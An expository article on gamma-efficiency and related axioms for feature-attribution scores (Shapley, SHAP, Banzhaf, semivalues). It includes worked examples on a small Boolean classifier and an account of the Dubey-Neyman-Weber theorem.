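# Gamma-efficiency: attribution scores that sum to a prescribed total

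## What are attribution scores, and what does efficiency require of them?

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input made up of features, such as a loan applicant's age, income and bank balance, or the patches of an image, and returns a number or a class. An attribution method gives each feature a score, a number meant to express how much that feature mattered to the output. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. Attribution is the narrower task of decomposing one prediction into contributions.

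The word "decomposing" suggests that the parts add up to the whole. In SHAP, the best-known family of scores, the scores of all the features sum to the prediction minus the model's average prediction. Game theorists call this kind of requirement efficiency. Some other scores have different totals. Gamma-efficiency is a looser requirement that the scores sum to a prescribed number, gamma, which may differ from the total that efficiency requires.

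### Features as players

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to estimate in advance what a player can expect from a game. In the notation of Hart's *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), a game has a finite set of players and a characteristic function v, which assigns every coalition of players a number called its worth. In attribution, the players are the features. The features in a coalition S keep their values from the instance being explained, and the features outside S are treated as absent.

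How to represent absence is a modelling choice. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives the example of an image cut into four large blocks, where an absent block turns black. One could just as well average over the training data. A different choice gives a different v and, in general, different scores.

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). With n features, the Shapley value of i is a weighted sum of these changes over all sets S that do not contain i:

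φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If the features arrive one at a time in a random order, the weight on S is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of i over all orders of arrival. With four features, the weight is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three of the others, and 1/12 when S contains one or two.

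Nobody has to accept the formula on the strength of this story about arrivals. The usual defence is axiomatic. Write N for the set of all features, and suppose for the moment that v(∅), the worth of the empty set, is zero. Four axioms then single out the Shapley value:

1. Efficiency: the scores sum to v(N).
2. Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither, their scores are equal.
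3. Additivity: if one characteristic function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
4. Null player: a null feature, one whose marginal contribution to every set is zero, has score zero.

Shapley's own 1953 list of axioms was shorter because his efficiency axiom already implied the null-player axiom. *Shapley value*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states this efficiency axiom for any set T that carries the whole game, meaning that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S. The scores of the members of T must sum to v(T). If i is a null feature, N and N without i both carry the game and have the same worth, so i must score zero. Anyone who drops efficiency from the 1953 list therefore has to add the null-player axiom separately.

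The proof of uniqueness, which Sarpong and Commey sketch, shows where efficiency is needed. For a nonempty set T, let u_T be the game in which a set has worth 1 if it contains all of T and worth 0 otherwise. The features outside T are null and score zero. Those inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry makes their scores equal, and efficiency makes them sum to 1, so each score is 1/|T|. The same reasoning gives the scores for any multiple of u_T. Every characteristic function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such multiples, so additivity determines its scores too. Efficiency is used only to fix the size of the common score, which the rest of the argument leaves undetermined. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026), which extends the axioms to models with several outputs, similarly describes relaxing efficiency as admitting more attribution rules but losing the Shapley characterisation.

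*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the value of a game v even when they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting v and its subgames (v restricted to fewer players). This partly answers the objection that a person with a single prediction to explain has only one game, and no obvious reason to care how a rule behaves on all the others.

### The total when the empty set has a worth

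Game theorists set v(∅) to zero because a coalition with no members earns nothing. But a model with no features fixed still has an average output, which is rarely zero. Efficiency for models therefore requires the scores to sum to v(N) − v(∅), as Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) state it in *Beyond Shapley Values*. The uniqueness theorem still holds, because subtracting v(∅) from every worth makes the function zero on the empty set without changing any marginal contribution. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) remark in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* that claims of efficiency for SHAP usually ignore the v(∅) term.

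The Shapley value meets the requirement. In any order of arrival, the marginal contributions are the successive changes in worth from v(∅) to v(N), so they sum to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley value averages these contributions over all orders, which leaves the sum unchanged.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define v(S) as the model's expected output given the present values of the features in S. This is the prediction itself when S contains every feature, and the average prediction, which they call the base value, when S is empty. They call efficiency "local accuracy", meaning that the base value plus the scores equals the prediction.

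Take a classifier with four features, each 0 or 1, whose output is

x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)),

and take the instance (1,1,1,1), for which the output is 1. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the average output is 5/16, since x1 is 1 half the time and the bracket holds in five cases out of eight. The SHAP total is therefore 1 − 5/16 = 11/16.

If we fix the features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2, the expected output starts at 5/16, rises to 5/8 after x1, 3/4 after x3 and 1 after x4, and stays at 1 after x2. The changes are 5/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 0, which sum to 11/16. Averaging each feature's change over all 24 orders gives the SHAP scores, which are 83/192, 27/192, 11/192 and 11/192 for features 1 to 4 (about 0.43, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.06). These also sum to 11/16.

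Efficiency fixes the sum of the scores but allows many ways to divide it. The steps of the single order are already an efficient set of scores, though a poor one, because features 3 and 4 play identical parts in the classifier but receive 1/8 and 1/4. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over orders yields efficient scores. Game theorists call this family of scores the Weber set, and the Shapley value is the member for which all orders are equally likely.

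Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness theorem on a result by the game theorist H. P. Young, who, as Hart reports, replaced additivity and the null player condition with a condition on marginal contributions alone. In SHAP this condition is consistency: if a feature's marginal contributions are all at least as large in one model as in another, its score is at least as large too. Lundberg and Lee wrongly claimed that this condition makes symmetry redundant, and van Batenburg gives a counterexample. Scores from one fixed order of the features are another counterexample. They are efficient, and they are consistent because each is a single marginal contribution, but they are not the Shapley value.

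Il Idrissi and colleagues think efficiency is the one axiom that matters for models. In their view, the others govern only how a rule aggregates worths into scores, whereas efficiency ties the scores to the quantity that someone wants explained. One of their examples is the model x1 + x2 + x1x2, where the two features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Both SHAP scores are complicated expressions involving ρ, but they sum to the prediction minus the model's average output, which is ρ. A reader who can't interpret either score alone therefore still knows what the two account for together.

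The argument is convincing when v(N) − v(∅) is a quantity of interest. That depends on the choice of v, and SHAP's expected output is only one option.

### Sufficient sets and the 0/1 function

A second line of work, called formal explainability, starts from logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient, or a weak abductive explanation (WAXp), if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the same prediction whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee.

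Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, give the example of a lender that accepts anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old applicant borrowing for education, with a credit score of 750 and 60,000 in the bank, has three minimal sufficient sets: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If she were told only about her age and purpose, she would not know whether her credit score had counted. Listing all three sets would solve this, but the list can become too long to read for larger models, so Biradar and colleagues turn the sets into scores.

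For that purpose, one can define a characteristic function that assigns 1 to sufficient sets and 0 to all others. A feature's marginal contribution to a set is then 1 if the feature is critical, meaning that the set is sufficient with it and insufficient without it, and 0 otherwise. The idea comes from the study of voting, where Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a member's power in 1954 by the chance of being critical to a winning coalition. Létoffé and colleagues apply the definition to features and criticize SHAP, which measures changes in expected output, for overlooking criticality altogether.

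In the four-feature classifier at (1,1,1,1), the minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so there are five sufficient sets. The table gives the critical features of each set and the Shapley weight on their marginal contributions.

| Sufficient set | Critical features | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1, 2 | 1/12 |
| {1,2,3} | 1, 2 | 1/12 |
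| {1,2,4} | 1, 2 | 1/12 |
| {1,3,4} | 1, 3, 4 | 1/12 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 1 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 is critical in all five sets and scores 4/12 + 1/4 = 7/12. Feature 2 is critical in three and scores 3/12, or 1/4. Features 3 and 4 are critical only in {1,3,4} and score 1/12 each, so the four scores sum to 1.

We can check the arithmetic using the uniqueness proof. The 0/1 function equals u_{1,2} + u_{1,3,4} − u_{1,2,3,4}, where the last term removes the double count for the set of all four features. Each game's worth is split equally among its members, so feature 1 receives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 7/12, feature 2 receives 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and features 3 and 4 each receive 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

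As in the example, efficiency on the 0/1 function requires the scores to sum to 1 for every non-constant classifier and every instance. This is because the set of all features is always sufficient, while the empty set is sufficient only when the classifier is constant. SHAP's total, by contrast, depends on the prediction and the distribution of inputs.

| Feature | Shapley score, 0/1 function | SHAP score, uniform inputs |
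|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 83/192 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 27/192 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 11/192 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 11/192 |
| Total | 1 | 11/16 |

Both columns rank the features in the same order, but their scores are not proportional. Feature 1 has about 58 per cent of the total in the first column and 63 per cent in the second.

Both functions have weaknesses. Biradar and colleagues cite earlier findings that SHAP can give a positive score to a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set, which is awkward if the score is meant to measure relevance. The 0/1 function ignores all differences between insufficient sets, as Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) point out in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*. In the example, {1} and {3} are both insufficient, so both have worth 0, even though the classifier outputs 1 on five in eight inputs when x1 is fixed at 1 and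 on only three in eight when x3 is fixed. Huang and colleagues propose a characteristic function that gives an insufficient set partial worth, according to how many nearby inputs with a different prediction it rules out. Under that function v(N) is not always 1, so the total that efficiency requires changes again.

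## What does gamma-efficiency say, and when does it rule anything out?

Some reasonable scores do not sum to the total that efficiency requires. One is the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which gives every set the same weight. On the 0/1 function with n features, a feature's Banzhaf score is the number of sets in which it is critical, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. In the four-feature classifier at (1,1,1,1), features 1 to 4 are critical in 5, 3, 1 and 1 sufficient sets, so they score 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. These scores sum to 5/4, but efficiency requires v(N) − v(∅), which is 1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to using such indices to explain models, traces the mismatch to the fixed weights, which do not generally make the scores sum to the worth of the full set.

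### The definition and its origin

Létoffé and colleagues define gamma-efficiency for an explanation problem E, which consists of a model and an instance. Let γ(E) be a real number. A score Sc is γ-efficient if

Σᵢ Sc(i; E) = γ(E),

where the sum runs over all the features. They describe the property as a way of relaxing efficiency, and they place no further condition on γ.

They took the property from Biradar and colleagues, who call it C-efficiency. Biradar and colleagues needed a substitute for efficiency because their scores use only the list of minimal sufficient sets. Their definition has no characteristic function, so there is no v(N) to divide. Their C is a function that assigns a real number to each pair of an instance and a model, and the scores must sum to that number. They add that the number may also depend on the scoring method. They deliberately left C open because they wanted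 different choices of C to lead to different scores.

Létoffé and colleagues changed the letter and extended the property to scores that use a characteristic function, including some that already satisfy efficiency. Huang and colleagues repeated the definition in 2025 and credited it to Biradar and colleagues.

### Any score passes if gamma is its own sum

Suppose someone explains the lender's decision by giving each feature a score equal to the number of letters in its name. Age scores 3, purpose 7, credit score 11 and bank balance 11. If γ is the total number of letters, here 32, these scores are γ-efficient.

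The same trick works for any score whose sum depends only on the model and the instance. If we define γ(E) as that sum, Σᵢ Sc(i; E), the equation holds by definition. This leaves out only scores whose sum also depends on something else, such as a sampling estimate that changes from run to run. We therefore can't learn anything from a claim of gamma-efficiency without knowing how γ was chosen.

Published proofs often derive γ from the score itself. Huang and colleagues show that their Banzhaf-like score is γ-efficient by summing the formula for one feature's score over the features and calling the result γ. Létoffé and colleagues refer to simplifying "the sum that defines γ" when they sketch the proof for most of their scores.

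Even the Responsibility index counts as γ-efficient under this reading. It gives a feature the score 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set containing that feature. Biradar and colleagues do not list a C for this index and characterize it by other properties, which they call incomparable to C-efficiency. Létoffé and colleagues list it as γ-efficient, with a γ that is hard to compute. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the index's scores do have a sum.

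When γ is defined separately, a claim about it can be false. Huang and colleagues also define a Shapley-like score using their characteristic function that counts nearby inputs with a different prediction. They group these inputs by which features must change to produce them. A set of features rules out a group if it fixes at least one of those features, and the set's worth is the number of inputs it rules out divided by the number of groups. One of their proofs gives γ as 1, but in their worked example the three groups contain 1, 4 and 2 inputs, and the scores are 5/6, 1/2 and 1, which sum to 7/3. Another of their proofs gives the correct total, which is the average group size. This average is 1 in the unweighted version of the score, where each group counts as one input.

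### What different choices of gamma exclude

If someone chooses γ before looking at a score, the property excludes every score with a different total. The table applies three choices of γ to the four-feature classifier and includes the Deegan-Packel index. For each minimal sufficient set, this index splits one unit equally among the members. There are two such sets, so its scores sum to 2. In the last column, v is the expected output for SHAP and the 0/1 function for the other scores.

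| Score | Total | γ = 1 | γ = number of minimal sufficient sets | γ = v(N) − v(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, 0/1 function | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| SHAP, uniform inputs | 11/16 | no | no | yes |
| Banzhaf, 0/1 function | 5/4 | no | no | no |
| Deegan-Packel | 2 | no | yes | no |

Even a γ chosen in advance is a weak constraint on its own. For each model and instance, it gives one equation for n scores, so n − 1 of them remain free. If γ can be any function of the model and the instance, the equations for different instances are unrelated. Any scores with a non-zero total can also be rescaled by a common factor to sum to γ.

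Gamma-efficiency rules out more when combined with other axioms. Biradar and colleagues characterize both the Deegan-Packel index and the Holler-Packel index, which counts the minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature. The other axioms are the same in both theorems, so only C separates the two indices. For Holler-Packel, C is the sum of those counts, which is the index's own total. This C excludes Deegan-Packel, but there seems little reason to require that total unless one already wants the Holler-Packel index.

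A constant or a simple count is easier to defend as a choice of γ, because it has a meaning apart from the score. With γ = 1 and non-negative scores, each score is a share of the whole. With γ equal to the number of minimal sufficient sets, there is one unit of importance to distribute for each set. Many scores can still have the same total. For example, dividing the Banzhaf scores by 5/4 gives 1/2, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10, which sum to 1, as the Shapley scores do.

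A constant total can also conflict with the other axioms. In a constant classifier every feature is null and must score zero, so the total cannot be 1. The count cannot be the total either, because it is also 1 here: the only minimal sufficient set is the empty set, which contains no features. Létoffé and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that classifiers are never constant. A constant total can also conflict with additivity. If the scores for v₁ and v₂ each sum to 1, additivity makes the scores for v₁ + v₂ sum to 2. So if the scores are additive, zero is the only constant that can be the total for every characteristic function. The Shapley score can consistently have total 1 on every 0/1 function because v₁ + v₂ gives the full set a worth of 2 and so is not a 0/1 function.

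Setting the total to v(N) − v(∅) gives ordinary efficiency and avoids both conflicts, because this total is zero when all features are null, and the total for a sum of characteristic functions is the sum of their totals. Combined with the other axioms, this choice also rules out far more. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) notes that the Shapley value is the only efficient one among the semivalues, a family that also includes the Banzhaf value. The rescaled Banzhaf scores are also efficient on the 0/1 function, but their scaling factor varies with v, which breaks additivity.

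### Does a prescribed total bound the scores and keep them from vanishing?

Biradar and colleagues give two reasons for wanting C-efficiency. It bounds the scores, and it prevents a method from always giving every feature zero.

The bound holds if the scores are non-negative, as all of theirs are, because no feature can then score more than the total. Without that condition, a large positive score can cancel a large negative one. For example, the model M(x1 − x2), where M is any positive number and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, has an average output of 0. Its prediction at (1,1) is also 0, so the SHAP total there is 0. But the scores are M/2 and −M/2, and their magnitudes grow without limit as M does.

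Even when scores are non-negative, the upper bound γ on each score can still be very loose. Huang and colleagues construct a decision tree with 3k features and 2ᵏ minimal sufficient sets. If γ is the number of those sets, the bound with 30 features is 1,024. If γ is defined as the sum of the scores, the bound rules nothing out, because any non-negative scores satisfy it.

γ-efficiency rules out all-zero scores only if γ is non-zero and defined independently of the scores. Otherwise, a method that gives every feature zero is γ-efficient with γ = 0. Ordinary efficiency doesn't always rule out all-zero scores either. For example, a classifier might have one feature, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and output that feature's value. When the value is 1, the prediction equals the average output, so the feature's SHAP score is 0 even though it alone determines the class.

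In their comparison of scores, Létoffé and colleagues mark SHAP as failing gamma-efficiency because its γ may be zero. They do so even though SHAP satisfies efficiency, which is a special case of gamma-efficiency under their definition. The test they apply is therefore stricter than the definition, and more useful.

A non-zero total only ensures that some feature has a non-zero score, and it could be the wrong feature. Létoffé and colleagues address this with a separate property, consistency with relevancy, under which a feature has a non-zero score exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

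### What the 1981 paper removed

Létoffé and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both write that past research has studied gamma-efficiency, and both cite only *Value Theory Without Efficiency* by Dubey, Neyman and Weber, a 1979 Yale discussion paper published in 1981. The paper covers semivalues, which satisfy the Shapley axioms "with the possible exception of the efficiency axiom".

They removed the axiom without prescribing another total. They kept a condition on additive games, in which each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition. A semivalue must give each player that amount, so the scores in these games still sum to v(N). In other games, the total is whatever the chosen semivalue produces. The 5/4 in the Banzhaf example, for instance, comes from the calculation, not from an axiom. The citation therefore supports the idea that a theory of value can do without efficiency, but not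 the idea of requiring some other total, which came from Biradar and colleagues.

Later papers explain the omission by the purpose of the scores. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) treats efficiency as dispensable for measuring players' power, but considers semivalues that lack it to be of limited use for sharing costs fairly. According to *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026), people who want only a ranking often regard efficiency as a redundant normalization. Efficiency is more than a normalization, however. Normalizing would multiply all the scores by the same number and preserve their ratios, but in the four-feature example the Shapley scores are in the ratio 7:3:1:1 and the Banzhaf scores are in the ratio 5:3:1:1.

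### An inequality instead of a total

One can also relax efficiency by replacing the equation with an inequality. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, score a feature by its largest marginal contribution to any set. They want to learn about the phenomenon behind the data, such as which genes are associated with a disease. They assume that v(∅) = 0 and that adding features never lowers a set's worth. For every set S, v(S) is then at most the sum of its members' scores, a property they call super-efficiency. This holds because, if the members of S join one at a time, the changes in worth again sum to v(S), and no change is larger than the score of the feature that caused it.

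They object to a fixed total because it makes duplicate features share credit. In one example the target is f1 AND (f2 OR f3), and the worth of a set is its mutual information with the target, a measure of how much the set reveals about it. The Shapley scores are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Adding three copies of f1 lowers its score to 0.15 and raises the other two to 0.18. Similarly, a scientist who measured several proteins triggered by the same mechanism would see each one lose importance just because the others were measured too. The largest marginal contribution of f1 doesn't change with the number of copies.

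Super-efficiency allows a larger total than efficiency does, but it also constrains the scores of smaller sets. In the four-feature classifier with the 0/1 function, every feature is critical somewhere, so Catav and colleagues' method scores each feature 1, for a total of 4. The Shapley scores fail the inequality: {1,2} has worth 1, but its members' scores sum to only 7/12 + 1/4 = 5/6. Here, the only scores that satisfy both efficiency and super-efficiency give the whole total to feature 1. Super-efficiency sets no upper limit on the scores, since doubling them preserves it. Catav and colleagues limit them with an axiom that selects the smallest function meeting their other requirements.

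### A different total for features with several levels

Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017), in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games*, still require the scores to sum to a prescribed total, but they change the total. They work on multicriteria decisions, where a function v describes how satisfied someone is with an alternative. Each attribute has a level from 0 to k, and a higher level is not always better. For example, a person's comfort depends on air temperature, humidity and speed, and is greatest at intermediate values, with a temperature of around 23°C.

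Ordinary efficiency would make the scores sum to v with every attribute at its highest level, taking v to be zero when every attribute is at its lowest. In the comfort example, that is the comfort of someone in the hottest, most humid and windiest conditions, and there is no reason to divide that quantity among the attributes. Ridaoui and colleagues want an attribute's importance to measure the effect of raising it by one level. Their efficiency axiom, together with their other axioms, gives the total

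Σₓ [ v(x + 1) − v(x) ],

where x runs over the alternatives with no attribute at level k, and x + 1 raises every attribute by one level.

They illustrate the difference with three attributes, levels 0 to 2, and a v that is 1 at (2,1,1) and 0 everywhere else. Raising the first attribute can only help. Raising either of the others from 0 to 1 can help, but raising it from 1 to 2 can undo the gain, so its overall effect is zero. The index gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, whereas ordinary efficiency would require the scores to sum to v(2,2,2) − v(0,0,0), which is 0.

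Ridaoui and colleagues do not use the term gamma-efficiency, but their total is an example of a useful γ, because it comes from an account of what importance should measure and one can calculate it from v without knowing the scores. When k = 1, the only x in the sum has every attribute at level 0, so the total is again v(N) − v(∅).

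## What did Dubey, Neyman and Weber prove?

Efficiency is a natural requirement when players have to divide what they earn together. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* starts from another use of a value, which is to describe the prospects of someone who takes a particular role in a game. For example, a person thinking of buying a seat on a company's board wants to know what it would be worth to her. Others may make similar estimates for the other seats, and the estimates need not add up to the worth of the whole board. Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber therefore dropped the efficiency axiom and determined which values satisfy the remaining axioms. Neyman had done this independently of Dubey and Weber, and the paper contains the results they had in common.

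### The Shapley value as a utility

Shapley suggested in 1953 that one could regard his value as a utility, and Alvin Roth made this precise in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility* (1977). A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is a numerical scale for a person's preferences, on which a gamble's utility is the expected utility of its outcomes. Roth applied such a scale to preferences over positions in games and showed that it is the Shapley value exactly when the person is neutral to both ordinary risk and strategic risk.

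Ordinary risk comes from chance, such as a coin toss that decides which of two games a player will play, while strategic risk comes from the other players. The game u_T from the uniqueness proof isolates strategic risk. In it, a coalition has worth 1 if it contains all r members of T and worth 0 otherwise. A member of T might give up her place in this game for a sure payment f(r). If she is neutral to strategic risk, f(r) is 1/r, an equal share. If she doubts that the others will reach an agreement, she will accept less.

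The uniqueness proof used efficiency only to set each member's score in u_T to 1/r. In Roth's account, a person's attitude to strategic risk determines this number, and people differ in their attitudes. Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, calls this attitude a strategic risk posture and shows that it also determines the utility of bargaining games without side payments. He wrote a 1988 book chapter, *The expected utility of playing a game*, because he had been unable to tell a class which comparisons the Shapley value allows if it is a utility. Utility functions represent preferences, so people with different preferences will have different value functions. The Shapley value is one of many such functions, and someone who wants to describe prospects has no general reason to insist on it.

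### The four axioms

A semivalue assigns a score to every player in every game v with v(∅) = 0, and it satisfies four axioms:

1. Linearity: the scores for av + bw are a times the scores for v plus b times the scores for w.
2. Symmetry: renaming the players renames the scores in the same way.
3. Monotonicity: if adding players never lowers a coalition's worth, no player has a negative score.
4. Projection: in an additive game, where each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition, each player's score is that amount.

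This list omits the null-player axiom, which does not follow from Shapley's 1953 axioms without efficiency. It does follow from the axioms listed here. Consider the game u_T and a player i outside T. The game is monotonic, so i's score is at least zero. Let a be the additive game in which each member of T adds 1 and everyone else adds 0. The game a − u_T is also monotonic, because a rises by 1 whenever a member of T joins, while u_T rises by 1 only when the last of them joins. Player i's score in a − u_T is therefore at least zero. By projection, i scores zero in a, so by linearity i's score in u_T is at most zero, and hence exactly zero. A null player in any other game also scores zero, because that game is a linear combination of games u_T whose sets T do not contain that player.

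### The weights for a fixed set of players

Consider first the games on a fixed set N of n players. By a lemma in the paper, every semivalue on these games has the form

ψᵢ(v) = Σ pₛ × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over the sets S that do not contain i, and s is the size of S. The weights p₀, …, pₙ₋₁ are non-negative and satisfy

Σₛ C(n − 1, s) pₛ = 1.

Conversely, any weights that meet these two conditions define a semivalue. The binomial coefficient C(n − 1, s) is the number of sets of size s that player i could join, so the weights on all the sets he could join, of every size, sum to 1. A player's score is therefore a weighted average of his marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set he joins.

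The proof is a dimension count. As in the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value, the common score of the members of T in each game u_T determines the whole rule. By symmetry, this score depends only on the size of T, so choosing a rule means choosing n numbers, one for each size.

Now take the rule that gives each player his average marginal contribution to the sets of size k. There is one such rule for each k from 0 to n − 1. These n rules are linear, symmetric and linearly independent, so every semivalue is a combination of them with some coefficients c₀, …, cₙ₋₁. Two kinds of game give the conditions on the coefficients:

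- In the game where a coalition has worth 1 if it has more than k members, a player changes the worth only by joining a set of size k. His score is cₖ, and monotonicity makes it non-negative.
- In the additive game where player 1 adds 1 to any coalition and the others add nothing, player 1's score is the sum of all the coefficients. Projection makes this sum 1.

Dividing cₖ equally among the C(n − 1, k) sets of size k gives the weight pₖ.

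The 1979 discussion-paper version of this proof has a gap. It omits the step about players outside T and claims that the symmetric linear rules form a space of at most n dimensions. But giving every player v(N)/n is a symmetric linear rule, and no combination of average marginal contributions produces it, because it gives null players a share. The lemma is still correct, because the null-player argument above excludes such rules.

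The coefficients are easier to compare than the weights, since cₖ is the total weight on all sets of size k. With four players, the Shapley value's coefficients are all 1/4. The Banzhaf value gives all eight sets the same weight, so its coefficients are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

### What changes when players can be added

The lemma lets us choose one set of weights for three-player games and an unrelated set for four-player games. Dubey, Neyman and Weber prevent this by placing every game in a single infinite universe of players. Each game has finitely many active players, and the rest are null. A three-player game is then also a four-player game with one null player, so its scores must be the same either way. For a model, adding a feature that the model ignores must not change the other features' scores.

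The requirement links the weights for n players to those for n + 1. When player i joins a set S in the smaller game, he may be joining either S or S together with the null player in the larger one. Writing pₛ(n) for the weight with n players, we need

pₛ(n) = pₛ(n + 1) + pₛ₊₁(n + 1).

The Shapley weights pass this test. For three players they are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, and for four they are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. Adding neighbouring weights in the four-player list gives the three-player list.

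The three-player weights (0, 1/2, 0) fail it. They satisfy the lemma, since 1 × 0 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0 = 1, and they define a semivalue on three-player games that counts only contributions to sets with one member. In matching weights for four players, the first two would have to sum to 0, the middle two to 1/2, and the last two to 0. Since weights cannot be negative, the first and last conditions make all four weights zero, which contradicts the middle one.

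The paper's main theorem for finite games describes all the weights that pass for every n. A rule is a semivalue on the infinite universe exactly when

pₛ = ∫ tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dξ(t),

where ξ is a probability measure on the interval [0, 1], that is, a way of choosing a number t between 0 and 1 at random. The same ξ serves for every n, and different measures give different semivalues. The formula gives another way to see what is wrong with (0, 1/2, 0). With three players, p₁ is the average of t(1 − t), which can never exceed 1/4.

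Uniqueness depends on having games of every size. With two players, the weights are 1 − m and m, where m is the mean of ξ. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both have m = 1/2, so they agree on every two-player game.

### Two proofs of the theorem

The paper proves the theorem twice, and the first proof uses moments, the averages of t, t², t³ and so on. Let αₙ be the weight on joining all the other players when there are n + 1 players in total. The link between neighbouring sizes lets us calculate every other weight from these numbers by subtraction. With three players, for example,

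p₂ = α₂, p₁ = α₁ − α₂ and p₀ = α₀ − 2α₁ + α₂.

The weights sum to 1 in the required way exactly when α₀ = 1. The only other condition is that all the differences, for every number of players, are non-negative. By a classical theorem about moments, a sequence meets both conditions exactly when αₙ is the average of tⁿ for some probability measure on [0, 1], and this measure is unique. Substituting these averages into the differences gives the formula. For instance, α₁ − α₂ is the average of t − t² = t(1 − t).

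The moments connect the theorem to Roth's account. In the game u_T with r members, a member makes a difference only if all the others are already present, so her score is the moment αᵣ₋₁. This is the sure payment f(r), which is 1/r for the Shapley value and 1/2ʳ⁻¹ for the Banzhaf value. Someone who values her prospects by the Banzhaf value would give up a place in a three-member game for 1/4, while someone neutral to strategic risk would want 1/3. In a four-member game, the figures are 1/8 and 1/4.

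For a fixed player i, the second proof interprets the weight on S as the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The link between neighbouring sizes makes these probabilities agree across games. We can then describe all the other players by one infinite sequence of random variables, with a 1 for each player who arrives before i and a 0 for each player who does not. Symmetry makes the sequence exchangeable, meaning that reordering the players doesn't change the probabilities.

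Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s behaves as if we had drawn a number t from some measure ξ and then set each variable to 1 independently with probability t. For a given t, the probability that exactly the members of S come before i is tˢ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹, and averaging this over ξ gives the formula again.

This proof also explains, without any algebra, why (0, 1/2, 0) fails. Under those weights, exactly one of any two other players arrives before i. This is impossible with three or more other players, because two of them must both arrive before i or both arrive after.

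### Arrival times, and the Banzhaf and binomial semivalues

*Value Theory Without Efficiency* restates the theorem in terms of random arrival times. Every other player arrives at a time drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and player i arrives at a time drawn from ξ. If i arrives at time t, each of the others is already there with probability t. Player i's score is his expected marginal contribution to the set of players who arrived before him.

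| Measure ξ | Weight on a set of size s | Semivalue |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | s! (n − s − 1)! / n! | Shapley value |
| All mass at 1/2 | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | Banzhaf value |
| All mass at one point t | tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ | Binomial semivalue |

Binomial semivalues are named for the binomial distribution of the number of players already present when player i arrives. The Banzhaf value is the binomial semivalue with t = 1/2. At t = 0, player i always arrives first and scores v({i}). At t = 1, player i always arrives last and scores v(N) minus the worth of N without i. In a model, this last score is the effect of removing one feature while keeping the rest.

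In the four-feature classifier at (1,1,1,1), with the 0/1 function for sufficient sets, feature 1 is critical when the set it joins contains either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4, which has probability t + t² − t³. Feature 2 is critical when the set contains feature 1 but not both features 3 and 4, which has probability t − t³. Features 3 and 4 are each critical with probability t² − t³.

| Feature | t = 1/4 | t = 1/2 (Banzhaf) | t = 3/4 | t uniform (Shapley) |
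|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19/64 | 5/8 | 57/64 | 7/12 |
| 2 | 15/64 | 3/8 | 21/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/64 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 3/64 | 1/8 | 9/64 | 1/12 |

At t = 1/4, feature 2 scores almost as much as feature 1, because few other features are present and {1,2} is the smallest sufficient set. At t = 3/4, feature 2 scores little more than a third as much as feature 1, because features 3 and 4 are often both present and make feature 2 redundant. Choosing ξ therefore means deciding how much of the rest of the input to hold fixed when judging a feature.

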